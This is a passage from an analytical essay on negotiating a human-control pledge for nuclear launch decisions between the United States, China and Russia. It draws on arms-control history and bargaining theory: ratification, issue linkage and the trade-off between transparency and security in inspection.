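The president knows whether the rival will keep the agreement, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A hawkish president would sign only if the rival were going to comply, so a hawk's signature would raise the senator's estimate of the chance of compliance from, say, 50% to 100%. A sufficiently dovish president wants to cut spending anyway and would sign even if the rival were going to cheat, so the senator's estimate would stay at 50%.

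A dovish president can overcome this by persuading a well-informed and more hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty. That senator will want something in return, usually more money for weapons that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this payment the ratification premium. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know the president gave something for it, because they can see how much the president gave, and the endorser would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

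Two arms treaties with Russia illustrate the difference. The Senate unanimously approved the one George W. Bush signed in 2002. Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, had fairly similar terms but passed by 71 votes to 26, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain in 1979 over his arms treaty with the Soviet Union. He had requested 3% annual growth in defence spending after inflation, Senator Sam Nunn wanted at least 4 to 5%, and Carter eventually announced about 4%. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

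These cases differed in more than the president's reputation. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, and New START contained a newly negotiated inspection system that gave senators more to question. Opponents also had a partisan motive for denying Obama a success, which Kreps and colleagues concede is hard to tell apart from genuine hawkishness. Still, as the model predicts, Republican senators told reporters that Obama's eagerness for a deal was a reason to doubt it.

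A human-control pledge doesn't cut any weapons, so its ratification premium should be small. But a dovish president might still have to win support by funding military AI that the pledge doesn't cover, and a rival would then have to decide whether to judge American plans by the promise or the spending. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow had objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. They also expect Democratic presidents to avoid ratification where they can. Biden's Lima statement, which needed no vote, is consistent with that expectation.

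### Approval where voters have no say

Neither Xi nor Putin has to persuade a Senate. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the hawk's advantage depends on voters who know less than their leader and can remove that leader. He expects doves to be better placed to make peace with a rival in autocracies, because they want an agreement more and the public can't stop them. The insiders who might stop them tend to be experienced in foreign affairs, so they learn little from a leader's hawkish reputation.

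His two cases each paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove: Reagan with Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat in the peace between Israel and Egypt. Both cases ended in agreement, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it fails.

On this theory, a Republican president is well placed to sell a pledge in Washington, while in Beijing it matters more whether the leadership wants one. Leaders who want a pledge still have to win support from insiders such as military officers. Senior Soviet officials, including the chief of the General Staff, drafted the plan that Gorbachev announced in 1986. His adviser Andrei Grachev said that by adopting it, Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts. An American designing a pledge can't arrange this in China, but can leave part of the text for Chinese officers to write.

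### Four ways to put a name on the text

| Author | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Quick to produce; shows what the proposer will accept | The reader discounts it, sometimes with good reason |
| A neutral state | Neither rival has to accept the other's draft | It may misjudge what nuclear states can accept |
| Both rivals | Each side's experts have checked the words | Needs direct talks and tends to produce a narrow text |
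| Each state separately | Nobody has to accept anyone else's wording | The promises may differ and are easy to revise |

A rival's draft is the riskiest choice when it only repeats what that rival has already promised. The zero proposal suggests that a rival does better when it offers to give up something real. For example, an American draft on human control could add a commitment that the United States has not yet made on its own.

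A neutral sponsor looks useful, but it can't rescue a text whose scope the nuclear-armed states dislike. In the San Francisco survey, a proposal credited to unnamed analysts did nearly as well as one credited to Reagan. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that technologically capable middle powers can mediate between Washington and Beijing. When the great powers cannot check each other's AI, she argues, such states can build trust by certifying systems and translating between different sets of rules. But a state that is neutral on AI in general may not be neutral on nuclear command. India has its own nuclear weapons, and South Korea relies on American ones for its defence. Singapore has neither problem, but neither does Mexico, and no nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution 80/23.

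Jointly written proposals have the best record with China, though that record is very short. Sharing credit also helps win approval at home. The drafters would benefit from consulting a hawkish senator early, even if no vote is planned, because the next president may listen to that senator when deciding whether to keep the promise.

Parallel statements suit governments that can't agree on who should propose a commitment or in which forum. *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* (Baglione, 1997) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each took further steps on its own a few months after signing their strategic arms treaty in 1991. They lowered their readiness for war, decided to eliminate tactical nuclear weapons and sped up the cuts they had just agreed to. Relations between them were also improving fast. Rivals with neither a treaty nor improving relations would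 be relying on each other's unilateral statements, which either could change without asking the other.

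## Decide whether to tie it to other disputes

A government that would lose slightly from a pledge, or thinks its rival badly wants one, has a reason to ask for something in return. It may insist on progress on trade, Taiwan or missile defence first. This is called issue linkage, and it can either save an agreement or prevent one.

### How a package makes or breaks a deal

Linkage has a bad reputation because strong states use it to bully weaker ones. Tollison and Willett (1979) wrote in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of the 1970s seemed to come from countries trying to extend their power in one field into others. But they also used the economic theory of exchange to argue that two states can both gain by swapping concessions on different issues, as traders do by swapping goods.

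Take a pledge that A wants and B slightly dislikes, and a concession that B wants and A dislikes. The values are only illustrative.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge alone | +6 | −1 |
| Concession alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +4 |

A and B both gain from the package, even though B would refuse the pledge by itself and A would refuse the concession by itself. A could also pay B a little more than 1 to sign, but governments seldom pay each other for security promises. Where direct payment is not feasible, Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, suggests linking issues with offsetting gains and losses.

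Adding an issue can also do harm. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analyses how adding or subtracting issues can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, known as the zone of possible agreement. If B also insists on a third item, worth +1 to B and −4 to A, the package is worth −1 to A, so A rejects it, even though the two states together would have gained 4. Sebenius warns that extra issues also bring complexity, unforeseen connections and a need for more information.

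The example works only because A values the pledge at 6. A human-control pledge that covers only the final decision changes so little that it may be worth only about 1 to A. If A made a concession that set it back 3 in return, it would lose about 2 overall. An American president would be making this kind of trade by relaxing controls on chip exports in return for a sentence that Beijing was content with anyway.

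A package may also help enforce the pledge once it is signed. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking separable issues lets governments use spare enforcement power from one agreement to support another. Suppose a state would gain 2 by cheating on the pledge and lose 1 in cooperation, while it would gain 1 by cheating on a trade agreement and lose 4. If the agreements are separate, the state breaks the pledge. If any breach ends both, it would gain 3 and lose 5 by cheating on both, so it keeps its word. The advice reverses when the issues are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other more valuable. Like any penalty, the threat works only if somebody discovers the breach.

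### Why a state may hold back a pledge it likes

Suppose instead that B would gain 1 by signing the pledge today, but thinks that refusing might bring a package worth 5. If waiting would bring either the package or nothing, B should wait whenever the chance of getting the package exceeds 20%, because 20% of 5 is 1. B's refusal would then not be evidence that it wants to automate its nuclear forces.

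An open-ended offer makes waiting much more attractive. If B can still sign the plain pledge after failing to get the package, it risks only the delay. Let p be the chance of the package, and let a year's delay take 10% off the value of everything. B waits if

0.9 × [5p + (1 − p)] > 1

This holds for any chance above about 3%. The proposer can raise the threshold to about 22% by setting a deadline, but only if B believes the proposer would reject a late signature. A government that has spent two years urging everyone to sign will struggle to convince B of that.

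Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the temptation grows with the expected life of the agreement. Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats loses years of cooperation. Fearon accepts this as an account of how states enforce agreements, but points out that they must first settle the terms. A state that expects to live under the terms for decades gains a lot from better ones and loses relatively little by holding out another year.

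In his model, two states each hold out for a different deal, and going without an agreement costs both of them something every year. If neither gives way at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With a difference of 1, losses of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If they care more about the future and their discount rate is 5%, the average wait doubles to two years.

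Under the formula, the wait should be shorter for a one-sentence human-control pledge, because it gives the parties little to fight over. Tying the pledge to tariffs or Taiwan would give them much more to fight over, which should lengthen the wait. But going another day without the pledge does almost no harm to either side, so neither is in a hurry.

Fearon's own predictions also give reason to doubt that his argument explains refusals of the bare pledge. He predicts that states that expect no agreement to be enforceable will discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague for political purposes, or not bargain at all. An unverifiable pledge fits this case better than it fits the hard bargaining in the rest of his model. Holding out is therefore a more plausible reason to refuse a lasting treaty or a large package than to refuse a sentence like the one China accepted in Lima.

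Fearon also acknowledges that his model's main restriction is that it allows only two possible deals. When states can propose compromises in between, bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether caring about the future causes delay. His main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the greater American potential gave Washington a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as a plan to wait for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, had concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement the Soviet Union would accept. The same dispute arises over AI refusals today, since a state may refuse a commitment either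 because it is waiting for better terms or because it wants the option the commitment would forbid.

### Evidence from alliance talks

For a long time nobody knew whether linkage helped, because researchers mostly studied treaties that states had signed and could not see how often linkage had failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, searched diplomatic histories for failed talks on European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and compared negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. The offers substantially raised the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

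The true effect is probably smaller. Historians may have left out some trade offers made in failed talks, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. Once Poast allowed for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points.

Offers of this kind were also rare. Poast's full collection covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 produced an alliance. Only 20 included an economic offer, 12 of them about trade and 8 about aid, so a few cases could change the result. The estimate reverses for 1815 to 1859, with trade offers lowering the chance of agreement by 51 points, but that sample is even smaller. A possible reason is that governments did not yet value open trade, so offering it could not make up for what they disliked in a deal. In 1816 Britain would help Spain against rebels in its colonies only if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain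 refused.

Two other features make the study an uncertain guide to AI pledges. Negotiators may offer trade when they already sense that a deal is close, and comparing talks that are similar in other ways, such as army size, can't fully correct for this. The states in the sample also wanted to defend one another, whereas a trade concession between rivals may strengthen the country that the other side is arming against. Americans have this worry about selling advanced chips to China, so the concession that Beijing would probably value most is unusually risky for Washington.

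Linkage can also help a government at home. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, a study of American farm-trade talks with Japan and the European Union, Davis (2004) argues that linkage counteracts domestic opposition by raising the stakes of the negotiation, and that international institutions make the link more credible. Few companies or voters stand to gain from a human-control pledge, but a package could bring in supporters who care about the other issue.

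### What China tied to nuclear talks

In November 2023 American officials proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid dangerous encounters in space. None of these measures would have limited China's forces. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by May 2024 China had given no substantive answer and had declined to schedule another meeting.

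On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it was suspending the arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by letting other disputes block arms control.

This was linkage in the strict sense, because China named a condition. But the talks had stalled at least two months earlier, so the announcement may have given a public reason for a decision Beijing had made on other grounds. Washington was also very unlikely to meet the condition. In the terms of the worked package, China asked A for a concession that would hurt A more than the talks would help it, so the demand had the same effect as a refusal.

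The first official talks between the two countries on AI risks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, are a weaker case. The Chinese delegation criticised American export restrictions on computer hardware needed for AI research, according to an Associated Press report that Liang and Kuramitsu cite. The Americans complained about Chinese "misuse" of AI. Raising a grievance is different from making agreement depend on it, and there is no public evidence that China offered a human-control pledge in exchange for chips. It isn't certain that the pledge was a priority in Geneva, since an American spokesperson had declined the day before to say that it was.

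These episodes reflect a more general Chinese position that the two countries should stabilise their political relations before they take on nuclear issues. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, traces part of the trouble to the term "strategic stability". Western experts use it to mean a nuclear balance that discourages arms races and first strikes. China's leaders use it to mean the whole relationship, above all American willingness to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist peacefully and respect what Beijing calls its core interests. Biden and Xi may therefore have had different subjects in mind when they agreed in November 2021 to look into talks on strategic stability.

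According to Zhao, Chinese leaders also expect a stronger nuclear arsenal to help persuade the United States to accept such a relationship. If so, they have a reason beyond delay to insist on "politics first", because limiting the arsenal before relations improve would mean giving up the pressure they hope will improve them.

A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions doesn't reduce the number of warheads, so by this reasoning China has much less cause to withhold it. In May 2024, Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, still thought Beijing might hesitate to make the promise because Washington would not adopt no first use (NFU) or cut its stockpile (GZERO Media, *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*). Xi affirmed human control in Lima that November, four months after the suspension, although the United States had done neither and was still selling arms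 to Taiwan. China had tied formal nuclear talks to Taiwan but did not put the same condition on the one-sentence pledge, so the suspension doesn't show that China links everything to Taiwan.

### Russia's wider agenda

Russia has been more consistent. In January 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected an American proposal for nuclear arms control talks while the United States was supporting Ukraine. When Washington invited Russia that May to promise human control, Alex Brideau, also of Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Moscow might want to add the subject to the broader set of nuclear and non-nuclear security issues it wanted to negotiate. He did not think Russian silence would necessarily mean that Russia intended to use AI in this way.

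Brideau's forecast fits what Russia told the UN in October 2025, when it objected to separating nuclear AI from the rest of strategic stability. But the forecast is only an analyst's interpretation, and Russia may have objected for any of several reasons. It may want concessions on matters such as missile defence in exchange for signing. It may also believe that a promise about AI is pointless while those matters remain unsettled, or it may simply want a respectable reason to refuse.

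These motives would be easier to tell apart if the government named the concessions it wanted. A government that is really holding out for a package deal has reason to tell the other side, at least privately, what the package should contain. Russia does not appear to have said publicly what it would accept in return for a human-control pledge. "Strategic stability" covers so much that a proposer could make several concessions and still be told that the wider problem remained.

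### American linkage and the talks of 2026

The United States uses linkage too. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, got Japan to accept a textile agreement it didn't want by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. They refused to do the same with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, though they had similar leverage there. Under President Obama, American diplomats told Slovenia to take a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with the president, but the exchange never took place.

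Washington has also halted nuclear arms control over an unrelated conflict, as when Carter withdrew his treaty with Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By that standard, China's behaviour in 2024 was not unusual. An American official can reasonably call it dangerous, but would have to say the same of Carter's decision.

In 2026 the two governments discussed AI and trade through the same people. Before Xi's visit to the White House in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Both men also lead their countries' trade negotiations. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), American officials used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The White House later announced a "Super Intelligence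 Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. Bessent, rather than a defence official, also described the November understanding on human control to the press.

This puts AI alongside trade but doesn't necessarily make agreement on one depend on the other. Neither government's account of the September meeting, as Lonergan reports it, makes the AI dialogue conditional on tariffs or chips. Officials who handle both subjects are well placed to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but they may have discussed them together simply because the presidents were meeting.

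In October 2025, RSIS considered any further step after Lima unlikely in the short term, given relations between the two countries, but they agreed on the dialogue eleven months later. Better relations may have made this possible, which would support the Chinese view that politics comes first. But Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain AI development, shift the balance of AI power or involve any verification, so the two sides may not have needed much goodwill to accept them.

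### Link the pledge or isolate it?

Isolating an issue can save the part that both sides already accept. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests for six years. They were stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory and how inspectors would carry them out. They then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground, and Fearon notes that President Kennedy regarded the result as only part of what he wanted.

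Tying a pledge to other disputes exposes it to more accidents. If the pledge and three other matters each have an 80% chance of success, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four succeed is only 41%. In practice the outcomes are related, because a general improvement in relations would help all four and a crisis over Taiwan could stop them all in a week.

When several subjects are negotiated together, a dispute over one can hold up the rest. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The agriculture talks broke down in Brussels in December 1990, and negotiators missed another deadline in June 1993. Agreement on every other subject had to wait, although covering so many subjects also gave governments more concessions to exchange.

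The choice depends on why the other side is refusing. If the pledge would really leave it worse off, as in the first example, negotiating over the pledge alone will produce no deal, and a concession elsewhere may be the only way to get one. If the other side likes the pledge but is holding out for more, a concession may get the signature but also rewards the tactic. The next time someone offers that government a commitment with few drawbacks, it will put the chance of a package well above 20%.

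The choice also depends on how much the proposer can reasonably concede elsewhere. Given the values discussed here, a broad and checkable limit on AI in nuclear command might justify a real concession on another subject, but a sentence about the final decision probably would not. The sentence is also easier to keep separate from other disputes, because it leaves the parties so little to bargain over.

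However, talks can be kept separate from other disputes only if both governments agree. In 2024 the United States wanted to keep nuclear talks separate from the dispute over Taiwan, but China suspended the talks anyway.

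## Find out whether inspection would expose one side more

The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Inspectors who look for a forbidden test also see roads, bases and defences, so a government that has no plan to cheat may still refuse to let them in.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

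### How the trade-off blocks an agreement

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't agree to avoid arms races. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could in principle agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce, skip the race and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere. We also need to know why states refuse to do this.

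In the model, state B can develop a new weapon and state A wants to stop B from doing so. A can offer B better terms on whatever they dispute, or it can respond with force, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these choices affect each other.

Suppose everything in dispute between states A and B is worth 100 over the long run. An arms race would leave A with 60 and B with 30, destroying the other 10. A deal would save that 10, and A could offer B up to that much in return for not arming.

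**The transparency A needs.** B could take the reward and arm anyway. Suppose an attempt costs B 1 and has a 10% chance of success in any one period, and that success would leave B with 80 instead of 30. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. B loses the reward if it succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. If d is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, B keeps its word when

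(0.1 + 0.9d) × 10 ≥ 4

A therefore has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. This calculation ignores the discounting of future gains, which hardly changes the result. If B could arm faster, with a 20% chance of success, A would have to detect about 88% of failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies can detect enough attempts on their own, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, but otherwise B has to let inspectors in.

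**The loss from what inspectors learn.** Inspectors may discover where B's forces are weak, which would help A in a conflict. B can expel them and start arming, which is worth about 34 to it (a 10% chance of 80 and a 90% chance of 30, minus 1 for doing so), so a deal can leave A at most 66. If the inspectors' knowledge raised A's result in a conflict from 60 to 65, A would still prefer the deal. If the result rose to 70, A would do better by exploiting the knowledge, and B, expecting this, would not let the inspectors in.

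Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to arm, because B would lose nothing by opening up as far as A wished.

The model also implies that a state has less to lose by cheating on an agreement that saves less. If the race in the example destroyed only 5, A would have to detect about 78% of failed attempts instead of a third. A human-control pledge saves little money, and engineers can change software quickly, so checks on it might have to be very good. But a state needs no inspectors if it knows that its rival sees no advantage in automating launch decisions.

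### When no level of inspection suits both

Suppose inspection is rated from 0 (no access) to 10 (access anywhere at any time). State A needs at least 6 to be confident that state B isn't cheating, but B can accept at most 4 before the inspectors learn too much. No treaty is possible, although both states would prefer restraint to a race. A compromise at 5 would still leave A unable to trust B and B dangerously exposed.

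A less revealing inspection method can restore an overlap between the amount of checking A needs and the amount B can accept. Suppose ordinary inspection reveals one unit of secrets for every unit of checking, and B can tolerate revealing 4 units. If a new method reveals half as much, B can accept 8 units of checking instead of 4.

| Method | Secrets lost per unit of checking | Least that A needs | Most that B can tolerate | Levels both accept |
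|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 1 | 6 | 4 | None |
| Less revealing method | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 to 8 |

American negotiators found such a method for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked similar. The Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. They also asked for access to only one production plant. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. (Whether tracking AI chips or testing software could do the same job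 for AI is a separate question.)

Soviet leaders had also changed their view of inspection. They now thought that their armed forces resisted it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real military strength, so they expected it to do them less harm. This change came under a new leader, which fits Vaynman's argument in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. She argues that states which expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

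A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying could in theory avoid the trade-off. But both states would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s.

Most treaties limit both sides, so each state both inspects and is inspected. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their appendix and find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state. If the United States could tolerate inspection up to level 8 and China only up to level 4, a treaty that needed level 6 would fail even with identical rules for both sides, just as it would if both could tolerate only level 4.

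### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

How much inspectors need to see, and what else they learn, depends partly on the weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and rated each high or low on two properties.

- *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. They judged it by a technology's physical features, the way makers develop it, the way armed forces deploy it and the speed at which an owner could convert a civilian version. A low score means that inspectors have to look more closely.
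- *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Inspectors who examine them are more likely to learn about other weapons or commercial products.

Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could visit. |
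| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections or banned only what they could observe. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Only close inspection could have settled such arguments, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". The same governments did agree on missiles in this period.

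#### Where AI belongs

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they extrapolate from their results to place it in the dead zone. They reason that any difference between military and civilian systems will lie deep in the source code, and that AI will spread so widely that inspectors who saw the code might learn about many other weapons and products. They expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" and suggest restricting how states use it instead of what they possess.

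The prediction is plausible for military AI as a whole, but the data can't establish it. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and communications, partly because states have little to gain from limiting them. A program that sorts radar returns would probably fall under the same exclusion.

The answer also depends on the kind of AI, so AI as a whole can't be given a single score. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same two properties but reach the opposite conclusion about a state project to build superintelligence, meaning an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect such a project to be verifiable because it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This looks optimistic, since commercial laboratories already train very capable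 general models for ordinary customers.

Nuclear command software also fits the scheme badly because integration measures how many other secrets lie nearby, without accounting for how much damage a single secret could do. The software has few uses and runs on isolated networks, so its integration is low and inspection ought to be tolerable, as it is for civilian nuclear plants. But an inspector in a command centre might learn how to stop a country from retaliating, while an inspector at a power station learns little about how it would fight.

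The coding also involves judgement. The dead zone contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe count the one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their theory because states could not verify it properly. They also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why the superpowers failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate, credit the growing visible difference between military missiles and space rockets. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered.

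Their advice to regulate behaviour suits a human-control pledge, which is already a rule about behaviour. They admit that other states can respond to a violation of such a rule only after the damage is done. That is a serious weakness when the violation might be a nuclear launch.

### Two fears that lead to opposite demands

An official who calls a proposed inspection unfair may be worried about exposure or about one-sided detection.

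Inspection exposes one state more than the other if inspectors would learn more of military value about it. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to be more exposed. In an open state, newspapers already report much of what inspectors might see, and civilian firms own many of the sites. In a closed state, a visit to a military factory may also reveal the condition of the economy, corruption or discontent in the army. A state with a small, hidden arsenal has a further reason to worry.

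One-sided detection means that an open society's violations become public while a closed society's stay secret. If journalists, courts or legislators would reveal 50% of violations in an open state but only 10% in a closed one, the same promise restrains the open state much more. Inspectors who caught half of the violations that would otherwise stay hidden in each state would raise the detection rates to 75% and 55%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 20.

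A government that fears exposure will therefore want fewer inspections, while one that fears that only its own violations will be detected will want more. Coe and Vaynman find this division in the Cold War. American officials favoured inspections because they believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, while the Soviet Union resisted inspections.

The division was less clear than the public positions suggested. In a 1951 estimate cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA judged that the United States would learn more from inspections in general because the Soviet system was closed, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. Washington also sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected to gain the moral high ground when Moscow refused. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs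 of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected to doing this in talks on chemical weapons, because they did not want to offer an inspection scheme that the United States could not accept.

### Open Skies, 1955

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, rejected it the same day. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), he said it would merely let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He also objected that it left all existing weapons in place. Eisenhower replied that the flights would reassure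 people against a surprise attack.

Eisenhower did not deny that the aircraft would gather intelligence. A year later, he wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that such intelligence was "desirable and necessary" because it would show that neither side was preparing a massive attack.

The plan set the same terms for both sides, but the Soviet Union concealed far more of its territory than the United States did, so it had more to lose. Soviet behaviour fits this explanation. Khrushchev asked Eisenhower to accept a Soviet plan for ground inspectors at sites such as ports and airports, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Eisenhower thought it would take too many inspectors, but offered to accept it if Khrushchev accepted the flights. Khrushchev did not answer. In November 1956, Moscow proposed aerial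 photography up to 500 miles on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*. That zone contained most of the forces facing each other but very little Soviet territory. In 1959, Moscow also accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. It evidently objected to certain kinds of inspection in certain places, not to all inspection.

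According to the American record of the conversation, Khrushchev called the plan propaganda and said that both intelligence services would benefit. He did not claim that his country would lose more. That is an inference from the Soviet Union's secrecy and its later offers. Some Americans feared the plan too. Senator Knowland, a leading Republican, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights over the United States.

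### How many test-ban inspections a year?

An underground nuclear explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, experts who met in 1958 thought that unidentified tremors at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion might alone lead to as many as 100 requests for inspection a year. The United States and Britain insisted on inspections. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, reports that the Soviet Union thought instruments outside a country's borders were enough, while the Western powers feared that a treaty without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent.

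The argument then turned to how many inspections each country would have to allow every year.

| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10, down from 12 to 20 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In November 1961, between the first two dates, Moscow withdrew its offer altogether and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a TIME chronology that also gives the figures for 1960 and February 1963. The figures for December 1962 come from Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev had the impression that Arthur Dean, an American ambassador, had indicated that two to four inspections might be enough. Dean told Kennedy he had mentioned only eight to ten. If Khrushchev sincerely believed the lower figure, he thought he had already met the American demand and Washington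 had then raised it. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that in April 1963 the State Department was still telling its ambassador in Moscow how to deny that it had ever offered two to four.

Even the small difference between three and seven inspections could matter. Suppose that 100 unidentified tremors occurred in a year, that ten were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Seven inspections would have a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 27% chance. Real inspectors would concentrate on the most suspicious tremors, so both figures are probably too low. American officials worried mostly about missing violations, the side of the trade-off we would expect an open society to stress.

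American analysts concluded in 1963 that Soviet leaders mainly worried that inspection of their territory might reveal targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in an attack. The analysts also thought that Soviet leaders disliked having any outside authority on their soil.

Kennedy took the spying complaint seriously. He recognised that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and he offered to accept any reasonable safeguards while inspectors travelled to a site, provided the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place. The two governments also discussed a less revealing method, unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory. Khrushchev suggested three locations. Kennedy replied that the stations needed to be in the main earthquake zones to reduce the number of suspicious tremors, and in January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of them.

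He did not offer more inspections, however. He told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he had accepted two or three a year only to reach an agreement. The risk of exposure alone does not easily explain this, since a state that can tolerate three escorted visits can probably tolerate four. Pride, bargaining and the misunderstanding over Dean's figure may also have kept the two sides from agreeing.

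### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

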